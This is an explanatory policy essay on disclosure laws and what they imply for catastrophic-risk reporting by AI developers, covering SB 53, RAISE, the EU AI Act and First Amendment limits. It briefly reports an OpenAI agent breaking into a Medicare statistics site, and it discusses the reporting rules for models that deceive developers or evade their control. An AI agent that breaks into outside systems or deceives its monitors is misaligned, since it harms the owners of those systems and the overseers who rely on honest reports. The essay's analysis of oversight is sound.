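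The inventory also counted pounds without adjusting for how poisonous each chemical was or how many people it reached. Newspapers published lists of the biggest polluters. Executives wanted their companies off those lists by the following year, so they looked for quick ways to cut the total weight of their releases, even when another chemical, released in smaller amounts, was more dangerous. A company could also switch to a toxic chemical that wasn't on the government's list.

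### Too many warnings

Proposition 65 sets a threshold for risk, but shoppers see much the same warning whether a product is barely or far above it. In a 1988 study, the economist W. Kip Viscusi found that people who read the law's warning on food thought the cancer risk was far higher than the threshold. In 2016, Viscusi, Lisa Robinson and Richard Zeckhauser compared such labels to an alarm that sounds the same for a puppy as for a wolf. People who believe the labels will worry about small risks, while those who have learned to ignore them may miss serious ones.

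Businesses have reason to warn even when they don't need to, because private citizens can sue to enforce the law and keep a quarter of the penalties, while an unnecessary sign costs almost nothing. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that Starbucks and other companies had to warn customers about acrylamide, which forms when coffee beans roast. The state exempted coffee the next year after concluding that drinking it poses no significant risk of cancer. Some businesses have challenged particular warnings on free speech grounds.

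The law may still work in ways customers don't see. Claudia Polsky and Megan Schwarzman argued in a 2021 article that companies often remove a listed chemical to avoid having to post a warning or face a lawsuit. If they are right, counting how many shoppers read the signs underestimates the law's benefits. An AI company can't remove a risk of catastrophe so easily, so a compulsory warning on every chatbot would probably cause warning fatigue without much of the benefit.

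Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil studied more than a dozen disclosure policies for their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. They found that information changes behavior when people receive it in time for a decision they already make, and when the company notices their response and has a reason to improve. In Los Angeles County, for example, diners see a restaurant's grade of A, B or C in the window before they go in, and an owner who is losing customers can clean the kitchen. An early study credited the grades with reducing food poisoning, though later researchers disputed that.

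The book treats the federal government's color-coded terrorism alerts as a failure. An "orange" alert meant that the risk of attack was high, but it didn't tell Americans where an attack might happen or what they should do. The government abandoned the system in 2011. An AI executive who announces a 20% chance of catastrophe gives ordinary people similarly little information they can act on.

People can still use complicated information if somebody makes it relevant to them. In 1998 the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched a website where people could enter a zip code to see which companies were releasing toxic chemicals nearby. Sanders found evidence that new data from the inventory changed households' beliefs about local pollution, although earlier studies had found no effect on what households did.

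### Worst-case scenarios at chemical plants

The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments required plants holding large amounts of dangerous chemicals to describe the worst accident they could have. This requirement is the closest precedent for making companies publish an estimate of a possible catastrophe, but Congress restricted public access to the estimates shortly after companies submitted them.

EPA told each plant how to construct its worst-case scenario. For a toxic gas, a plant had to assume that its largest tank emptied within ten minutes, in weather that kept the gas concentrated, and that any safety equipment that needed power failed. It then calculated how far the gas could travel, drew a circle of that radius around the tank, and counted the people who lived inside. The scenarios didn't include a probability. Industry objected that they were unrealistic, partly because so many things had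 to go wrong at once. But every plant used the same assumptions, so the results were easy to compare. At about 125 plants, the worst accident would endanger at least a million people.

EPA planned to publish the scenarios online so that anyone could compare plants. A similar state program in New Jersey gave some reason to think this would help. Within three years, 80% of the state's water treatment plants had eliminated or reduced their use of chlorine gas. A DuPont official on EPA's advisory committee then argued that a searchable national database would help terrorists choose targets. Supporters of publication replied that the danger came from the chemicals, and that a terrorist could learn a great deal by driving past a plant.

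Beierle writes that the committee commissioned a security study in 1997, which concluded that publication would double the risk of an attack but that the risk would remain "very small." Critics pointed out that doubling a risk means little when nobody knows the original risk. Nine of the committee's ten members still supported putting the data online, with some obstacles to searching for targets. Industry representatives took their concerns to the FBI, which opposed the plan. In 1998, terrorists bombed two American embassies in Africa, and EPA gave up on the website that November.

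Anyone could still have requested the database under the Freedom of Information Act and posted it online, until the U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) prevented this. Under the rules that followed, people could read paper copies in about 50 federal reading rooms after showing identification, but couldn't photocopy them. They could see every scenario for their own area but only ten a month for plants elsewhere. By early 2002, only 33 people had visited the reading rooms to see them, 25 of them in Washington. After September 11, 2001, EPA also took down the less sensitive summaries it had left online.

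A list of plants ranked by how many people each could kill would help someone choose a target. The FBI agreed with the chemical industry about this and had no obvious commercial reason to do so. The industry's own motives were easier to suspect, because it had spent the early 1990s trying to weaken the definition of a worst case and had barely mentioned terrorism until EPA settled on a definition. The restrictions also had a drawback, since EPA expected publication to make accidents fewer and less severe. Congress held hearings on hiding the data without seriously considering how to make the plants safer.

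The scenario is relevant to AI because it shows that a government can standardize an estimate of a disaster that has never happened. It also shows that disclosing the details of an estimate can be more dangerous than disclosing its size. If a company disclosed that a particular model could help someone make a pathogen, thieves would know which model to steal, so this detail, too, should go to a government agency first. The failure of the reading rooms shows that access is not enough, and that officials who receive sensitive information on the public's behalf must read it and have the power to act.

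### What a useful disclosure about AI would need

Graham and Miller list six parts of a disclosure system: a purpose, a target, a scope, a structure, an audience and a means of enforcement. For AI companies, the hardest choices are how to measure the danger, who should receive the information, what should trigger a report, and how to check it. A chief executive's belief about how likely a catastrophe is makes a poor basis for disclosure on most of these points.

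There is no standard measure of catastrophic AI risk, so two executives who both estimate it at 15% can mean different things. One might be estimating the chance of extinction this century, and the other the chance of any civilization-scale disaster within ten years.

There is also no clear event that would trigger a duty to report a belief. A failed test happens on a particular day, but an executive's estimate of the probability of catastrophe can drift from 8% to 12% over several months without the executive noticing. A law that required a report at 10% would give executives a reason not to think about the number too carefully.

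Legislators and regulators are the obvious recipients of an executive's estimate of catastrophic risk, but they would struggle to check it. They could search the executive's emails for signs of lying, but they couldn't check the estimate the way they could check reported toxic releases against a monitor outside the building. An executive could also look less worried just by giving a lower number, whereas a company that wanted its toxic releases to look smaller at least had to reclassify something.

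A signed company estimate would be better. A regulator could specify the event, the period and the assumptions, as EPA did for chemical plants. For example, it might ask for the probability that a particular model will contribute to an accident that kills at least 1,000 people within a year of its release. The chief executive would have to sign the answer and attach the test results behind it. But companies would have an incentive to choose the lowest number they could defend, especially if newspapers ranked them by it. A partial remedy, based on the product safety law, is to make companies submit the evidence even if they dispute that it shows any danger.

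The regulator could also ask for a range of estimates. Suppose seven senior people at a company separately estimate the chance of such an accident at 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The median is 5% and the average is about 12%, so a company reporting only one figure could choose which of these to report. Reporting all seven would show that two of the people best placed to know put the risk at 20% or more. The seven would have to give their estimates privately and before any discussion, or junior members might copy the chief executive.

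Finally, companies could publish a record of their past forecasts. Each January, an executive might state the probability of each of ten events happening by December, such as one of the company's agents breaking into an outside system. The Brier score is a simple way to score these forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better.

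Suppose six of the ten events happen. An executive who gave all ten a 90% chance would score (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.33. One who gave them all a 60% chance would score (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25, so the first executive did worse than guessing and the second did only slightly better.

A regulator would need to choose the questions, since a company could otherwise pick easy ones. An executive who forecasts next year's incidents well could still be badly wrong about extinction, and no one could check that forecast after an extinction. But if he had underestimated his own company's incidents three years in a row, legislators would have good reason to distrust his reassurances about larger dangers.

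## Transparency laws for frontier AI developers

Legislators have begun to write right-to-know laws for AI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish or report some of their risk evidence and forbids them to make false statements about catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require executives to say how likely they think a catastrophe is.

### What California requires

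SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

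- Give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- Evade the control of its developer or user.

This threshold is far below extinction. But because the harm must come from a single incident, the definition may leave out a slow loss of human control over many years.

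A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it does about the results. When it releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its risk assessments, their results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security if published, but it must state what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

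Large developers must also assess the risks of models they use only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2. They send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers of any size have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control counts as an incident only if someone is killed or hurt. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

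OpenAI's agent hurt nobody when it broke into the Medicare statistics site, so OpenAI probably had to report the incident only if the agent also deceived the company's own monitoring. If it was reportable, the 15-day deadline passed on August 27 at the latest, two weeks before OpenAI emailed the Australian government. The report would have gone to California rather than Australia.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill than SB 53, in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes how legislators weakened SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, made the assessments of internal models confidential, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. Anthropic supported SB 53.

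### Who checks the reports

SB 53 doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be or how good a framework must be. A company can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it. Since breaking its own framework is a violation, the company also has a reason to promise less.

Many developers' safety frameworks were weak before SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), published the month before, scored them against a detailed list of criteria and found a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The criteria are the researchers' own and stricter than anything in SB 53, but by this measure most companies could improve a lot by copying one another.

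ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 protects some employees who report violations, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

An early dispute showed how hard it is to enforce a company's own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. Because companies write these frameworks themselves, they can benefit from unclear wording.

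Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. Because the report will be anonymized, readers may learn that a model deceived its developer but not which developer it was.

### New York, Illinois, Connecticut and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires published frameworks, transparency reports and confidential summaries of risk assessments, according to Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*. It differs from California's law mainly in its deadlines and fines. The European Union's rules are stricter about money:

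| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeated violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

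For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

Illinois's SB 315 will require developers to have an independent audit every year, beginning in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, a summary by a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. California gave up such a requirement. The Illinois audits assess compliance, so an auditor could find that a company had kept all its promises without determining whether its models were safe.

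Connecticut's SB 5 requires large developers to send their officers and directors a quarterly summary of employees' anonymous reports about catastrophic risk. A chief executive who received these summaries would find it hard to claim later not to have been told about the danger.

The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk." It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The companies that make these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company that gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request.

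A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, including loss of control, and to justify to the European Commission's AI Office why they consider the risk of each model acceptable. They also agree to forecast when they will build models that reach the next level of danger.

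This comes closer to requiring companies to disclose a credence than anything in the American laws. But a company may describe the probability with a word like "unlikely" instead of a number. The estimate is also the company's, so it could differ from what the chief executive believes. It goes to officials, and the public gets summaries at most.

### California's ban on false statements

The provision of SB 53 most relevant to what executives say forbids a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or how it manages that risk. It exempts good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances."

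The ban on false statements applies to the developer, which in practice means the company, so an executive who lies doesn't personally owe the penalty. The ban covers small developers too, but the penalty applies only to large ones.

The sentence isn't limited to official documents, so it probably covers an interview in which a chief executive speaks for the company. Amodei publishes his essays on a personal website, so Anthropic could argue that they aren't its statements. That argument would be difficult to make about an essay that describes Anthropic's models and plans and calls the company "we."

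The ban is broader than fraud law. The state doesn't have to show that anyone relied on the statement or lost money, which was the main difficulty with an executive who lies about extinction in an interview. It also doesn't have to prove scienter. The exception covers only statements that are both sincere and reasonable, so a careless executive can still be liable for a false statement he believed.

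The ban also covers only risks from the developer's own models. When executives discuss the chance of catastrophe, they usually mean the risk from AI as a whole, including their rivals' models and models nobody has built yet.

### Two statements under the California ban

Suppose a chief executive says on a podcast, "Our models can't help anyone make a biological weapon." A week earlier, his safety team reported that testers had got around the newest model's safeguards and obtained expert-level help with a pathogen in 3 of 20 attempts. The statement is false, and it concerns the company's own model and a danger listed in California's SB 53. The law doesn't define "material", but the statement probably qualifies because customers and officials would take fewer precautions if they believed it.

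If the chief executive had read the report, he wasn't speaking in good faith. If he hadn't, he may have been speaking in good faith, but denying such a danger without asking the safety team seems unreasonable. The company would probably be liable either way. He could have avoided this by saying that the company was still testing the model, if that was true.

Suppose another chief executive writes to a co-founder that she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, then tells an interviewer later the same day, "I'd put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 1%." Her statement to the interviewer is false because it misreports her own estimate. But the company would have a good defense, because she was talking about AI in general.

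If she had said the company's new model had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe while privately believing the chance was 20%, the ban would probably apply, and her message to the co-founder would be the main evidence. If she sincerely believed the 1% figure, the state couldn't show that she had misreported her belief. But the statement could still be misleading if she implied that the company's tests supported her when its own risk team had given estimates between 5% and 40%. The state would then argue that her statement was unreasonable, much as investors can challenge a sincere opinion that omits contrary facts.

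The ban therefore discourages executives from lying about their own companies' models, but it does little about the broad remarks on human survival that have caused most of the controversy.

### Does the ban reward silence?

A company can't make a false statement if it says nothing. In the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, one participant argued that an AI company is probably safest avoiding the subject of catastrophic risk in interviews and posts. The participant expected this problem to be worst when a company's representative wants to contradict prevailing opinion, as happened with Covid-19.

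The objection holds for voluntary statements. A warning can also be false or misleading, so an executive who believed a model was more dangerous than its test results suggested might worry that an unsympathetic attorney general would call her alarm unreasonable, a worry she could avoid by saying nothing.

However, a large developer can't avoid discussing catastrophic risk entirely, because SB 53 requires it to publish its framework and the results of its risk assessments. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, which legislators added while narrowing the bill, should also protect an executive who gives her real estimate, explains her reasons and admits how uncertain she is. A $1 million penalty is too small to deter a company with billions in revenue from speaking, and for the same reason it won't do much to deter one from lying.

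Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" the month SB 53 took effect, and he and Altman kept warning people for the rest of the year. So the ban doesn't seem to have silenced executives who already wanted to speak. It could still have discouraged others, but their silence would be hard to attribute to any one cause.

### When a company's statements don't match

A developer now describes the same dangers in public reports, confidential summaries for state officials, and risk factors for investors, while its chief executive discusses them in interviews. Pao and colleagues, partners at the law firm Cooley, call the result a "dual misrepresentation risk." If two of these accounts conflict, the company may have broken the AI law with one and securities or consumer protection law with the other.

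They illustrate this with a lawsuit over Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company. In October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise suggested publicly that the car had stopped on impact, although it was obliged to tell state and federal regulators what had happened. The full story came out after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in Michigan let their main claims proceed. The judge compared Cruise's public statements with the regulatory record and found the differences sufficient to support the allegations that the statements were false and that the company knew it.

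The court also held that investors couldn't sue over the description of the cars as "fully driverless," which meant only that nobody sat in the car to take over. But they could sue over "Level 4 autonomy," because an engineering standard defines that term and the court could check whether the cars met it.

An AI company could get into similar trouble by telling investors it had seen no "critical safety incidents" after reporting one to California. The report would be exempt from public records requests, but investors who sued could still demand the company's own copy. The quarterly summaries in Connecticut could also show what the directors knew when the company described its risks.

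A company's statements about risk can differ without being inconsistent. A company might report to California that its current model poses very little catastrophic risk while its chief executive tells a reporter that there is a 20% chance of AI causing a catastrophe. Both could be true, since the report covers one model and the chief executive's estimate also covers future models and other companies. But if the company tells investors that the whole subject is speculative, that would be harder to reconcile with the chief executive's estimate.

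Pao and colleagues advise companies to have one group review every statement about AI, use the same terms everywhere, and record the evidence for each claim before making it. They also recommend plain, nontechnical language in public and caution with words like "all" and "fully." The first three practices would make companies more honest, but the advice on public language might just make their statements vaguer, since vague statements are hard to contradict. The reports required by law limit how vague a company can be, but executives can still speak in generalities in interviews.

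### Federal law

Congress still hadn't passed a comprehensive AI law when Keith (2026) described the debate on December 2 in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Much of that debate is about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President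 or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute, and a president can't repeal a state law by executive order.

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026. It would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of review, says the government would license the reviewers and could revoke the licenses of those whose work proved unreliable.

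The original bill would have stopped states from adding their own obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand. It would also require disclosures and audits when companies use AI to build better AI, but Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump could veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) therefore describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

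Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would put AI developers in a position more like Boeing's. Before releasing a powerful model, they would have to give the National Security Agency access to it, along with information about its training and safety tests. The agency would have 30 days to review the model and could extend the review by 30 more, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. Hiding a failed test would then mean deceiving the officials deciding whether to allow the release. Trump's June 2 order set up only a voluntary review and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

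### Amodei's five principles

In his essay of November 30, Amodei proposed that federal law should require five things. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and other news reports describe them:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a model before training it or using it internally, as well as before selling it.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
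3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with "employee-like access."
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
5. Companies couldn't make their models more capable beyond set limits unless their safety measures had kept up.

According to InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), states could pass stricter laws, and companies that followed the rules could still be sued in tort. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators and plans to try a 14-day waiting period, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants Congress to impose.

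Embedded evaluators would do the most to improve disclosure. Under SB 53, officials learn what a company chooses to write down and send. An evaluator working inside the company could read the original test results and learn which engineers disagreed with the official summary. If an evaluator with access to the security team's records had been at OpenAI in August 2026, the Australian government might have heard about the Medicare breach weeks earlier.

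If evaluators' contracts let them report only to the company's management, they couldn't warn anyone else about what they found. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers can't change what companies do unless they have other tools as well. The government's power to block a model would be one such tool.

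Some politicians think Amodei's plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Executives' beliefs about the risks of building such AI would matter much less under their bill, because building it would be illegal.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, thinks the plan is self-serving. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article about him. Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. In August 2026 he said that testing models before release would create a "DMV for AI," with companies waiting in line for permission while China caught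 up.

Sacks has a reasonable point about requiring approval before release, because a startup that must wait months for a test may run out of money, while Anthropic can afford to wait. People with very different politics share this concern. Bogen's organization has warned that outside testing could create "regulatory moats" that protect established companies.

The charge of self-interest is much weaker when applied to transparency laws. California's heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they burden Anthropic and exempt most startups. A rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still be good, so Anthropic's motives don't settle whether Congress should adopt a transparency law.

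Sacks considers it legitimate to worry that superintelligence could escape human control, but says companies exaggerate the danger. If he is right, mandatory disclosure should help his case, because people could compare an executive's warnings with the company's test results. California's ban on misleading statements covers exaggerating dangers as well as hiding them.

### Safety cases and signed statements

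Another proposal is to require developers to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring offshore operators to submit safety cases to a regulator after explosions on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. An AI company's safety case might argue that its model can't help make a pathogen, that its safeguards would stop anyone who tried to get such help, and that staff would notice if the safeguards failed.

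A safety case is a company's written argument that its system is safe. It shows the company's reasoning, so a critic can identify which step is wrong, whereas a list of test results leaves readers to work out what the results mean. Safety cases work less well when nobody understands the system, because a long and orderly argument can give a false impression of certainty. A company could also pay people to argue that its system is safe without asking whether its leaders believe it.

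None of Amodei's five principles would require executives to state their own estimates of catastrophic risk. Legislators could address that by requiring the chief executive to sign the company's risk report. Chief executives already certify financial reports, and a willfully false certification can lead to up to 20 years in prison. A modest version of this requirement could have the chief executive sign a sentence without a numerical estimate, such as, "This report does not describe the risk from this model as lower than I believe it to be."

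An executive who privately thought the report was too optimistic would then have to get it changed, refuse to sign, or lie in writing. An executive who wasn't worried could sign without pretending to be. The sentence would still cover only one model, so an executive who thought that model was safe but the next one might kill everyone could sign it truthfully.

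## Limits on compelled speech

If an American state ordered the chief executives of AI companies to sign a statement about catastrophic risk, an executive could sue and argue that the order violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The amendment restricts both censorship and compelled speech, which is speech that the government orders a person or company to make. It doesn't bind foreign governments, so the European Union can ask AI companies for risk estimates that an American state may not be able to demand.

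In 1943 the Supreme Court held that West Virginia couldn't make schoolchildren salute the flag. When a state forces people to declare a belief, it overrides their conscience, and listeners may think they mean what they say. Both concerns are much weaker when the state makes a company list the ingredients of a soup, so courts treat laws that require companies to state facts about their products much more leniently than laws that require people to declare beliefs.

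### Three levels of review

Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that judges apply to laws requiring disclosure:

| Test | When judges use it | What the law must do |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* review | "Purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures in commercial speech | Reasonably relate to a substantial government interest without being unjustified or unduly burdensome |
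| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech, such as advertising | Directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other laws that dictate what someone says | Serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to it |

Most disclosure laws survive the first test and few survive the third, so the judge's choice of test often decides the case.

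The first test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for women injured by a contraceptive device and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose this, reasoning that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding plain facts about his services.

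The Court narrowed this test in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held, by five votes to four, that *Zauderer* didn't apply because the notice was about the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." Companies can now argue that even a true statement fails the test if its subject is contentious enough.

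The majority added that it wasn't questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings. Justice Stephen Breyer replied in dissent that nearly every disclosure law requires someone to deliver a particular message, so the ruling could put much ordinary regulation in doubt.

### Where courts separate facts from opinions

In 2010 Congress ordered companies to investigate whether minerals in their products had financed armed groups in or near the Democratic Republic of the Congo. If a company couldn't rule this out, it had to say in a report to the SEC and on its website that the products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free." In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit struck down the required phrase by two votes to one, because the requirement made a company "confess blood on its hands." The court left the duty to investigate and report in place. An AI law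 could face the same objection if it made a company call its model "unsafe" instead of reporting what the model did in a test.

Two appeals courts reached opposite results on graphic cigarette warnings that a 2009 statute required. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit rejected the first set, which included a man exhaling smoke through a hole in his throat. It held that the images were meant to provoke emotion rather than inform, and that the Food and Drug Administration hadn't shown they would reduce smoking. The agency then designed 11 new warnings that paired statements about health risks with realistic pictures. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit rejected the tobacco companies' free-speech challenge to them, reasoning that an accurate picture can be factual even if it upsets people. The courts disagree less than the results suggest, because they reviewed different images and the D.C. Circuit had relied partly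 on a narrow reading of *Zauderer* that it abandoned in 2014.

Scientific disagreement can also make a warning controversial. Berkeley, California, made shops tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. In *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld the notice, which was literally true and didn't claim that phones cause disease. But in 2023 the same court rejected a warning that the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer, because many regulators disagree. A compulsory label saying that AI might cause human extinction would probably fail for the same reason.

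In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made social media companies report how their terms of service defined and treated categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California Social Media Platform Reporting Mandate Likely Violates the First Amendment*). The court applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement likely unconstitutional. It suggested that California could make companies disclose their existing moderation policies, but not make them address politically fraught subjects in categories the state had chosen.

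The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to report on how their services might expose children to harmful content and to plan how to reduce the danger. The court held that this, too, probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies give an opinion about what harms children. AI risk assessments look similar, since they also identify possible harms and explain what the company will do about them. However, the children's law was mostly about harm from other people's speech, while a report on whether an AI agent can break into a power grid is about what a product does.

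### The climate disclosure ruling of November 2026

California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 makes large companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 would make them publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sued to block both laws.

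On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld part of SB 253 for now. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the judges treated emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy as facts relevant to investors. Reports of those emissions were therefore commercial speech, and the requirement to make them passed intermediate scrutiny. The judges credited studies in which such mandatory reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8%. But they considered emissions by suppliers and customers too remote from a company's own business, so the requirement to report those emissions faced strict scrutiny and probably fails it.

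The Ninth Circuit found California's SB 261 likely unconstitutional in its entirety. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the judges reasoned that a company would have to predict new laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and then judge how climate change should affect its strategy. They thought California could have encouraged voluntary reports or regulated emissions directly.

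This ruling decides only what California can enforce while the lawsuit continues. A district judge must still determine whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without the part on suppliers and customers. Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked the whole law. In his view, company emissions data don't become commercial speech merely because investors might find them useful, according to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). If the full court or the Supreme Court adopted that view, it would threaten many disclosure requirements unrelated to climate.

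### xAI's suit, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

xAI has asked the Ninth Circuit to block AB 2013, a California law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. The summary covers the data's sources and approximate size, and whether it includes copyrighted or personal information. When xAI sued in December 2025, it argued that legislators wanted to root out bias in AI, so the law favored a viewpoint and should face strict scrutiny. It also said the summaries would give away trade secrets, according to National Law Review's *THE UNMAKING OF GROK* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI comply with the law, as Mother Jones' *Center for Investigative Reporting Files Brief in xAI’s Lawsuit* points out, which makes the claim about trade secrets harder to believe.

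In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. But he applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the *Zauderer* standard, which the Supreme Court has applied only to misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits" later.

The appeals judges seemed skeptical of xAI at a hearing on November 18, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They cited the new climate decision and one on drug prices. In the drug case, Koh (2025), in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi*, wrote the court's opinion upholding an Oregon law that makes manufacturers report on price increases. The court had not decided xAI's appeal by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California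 force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

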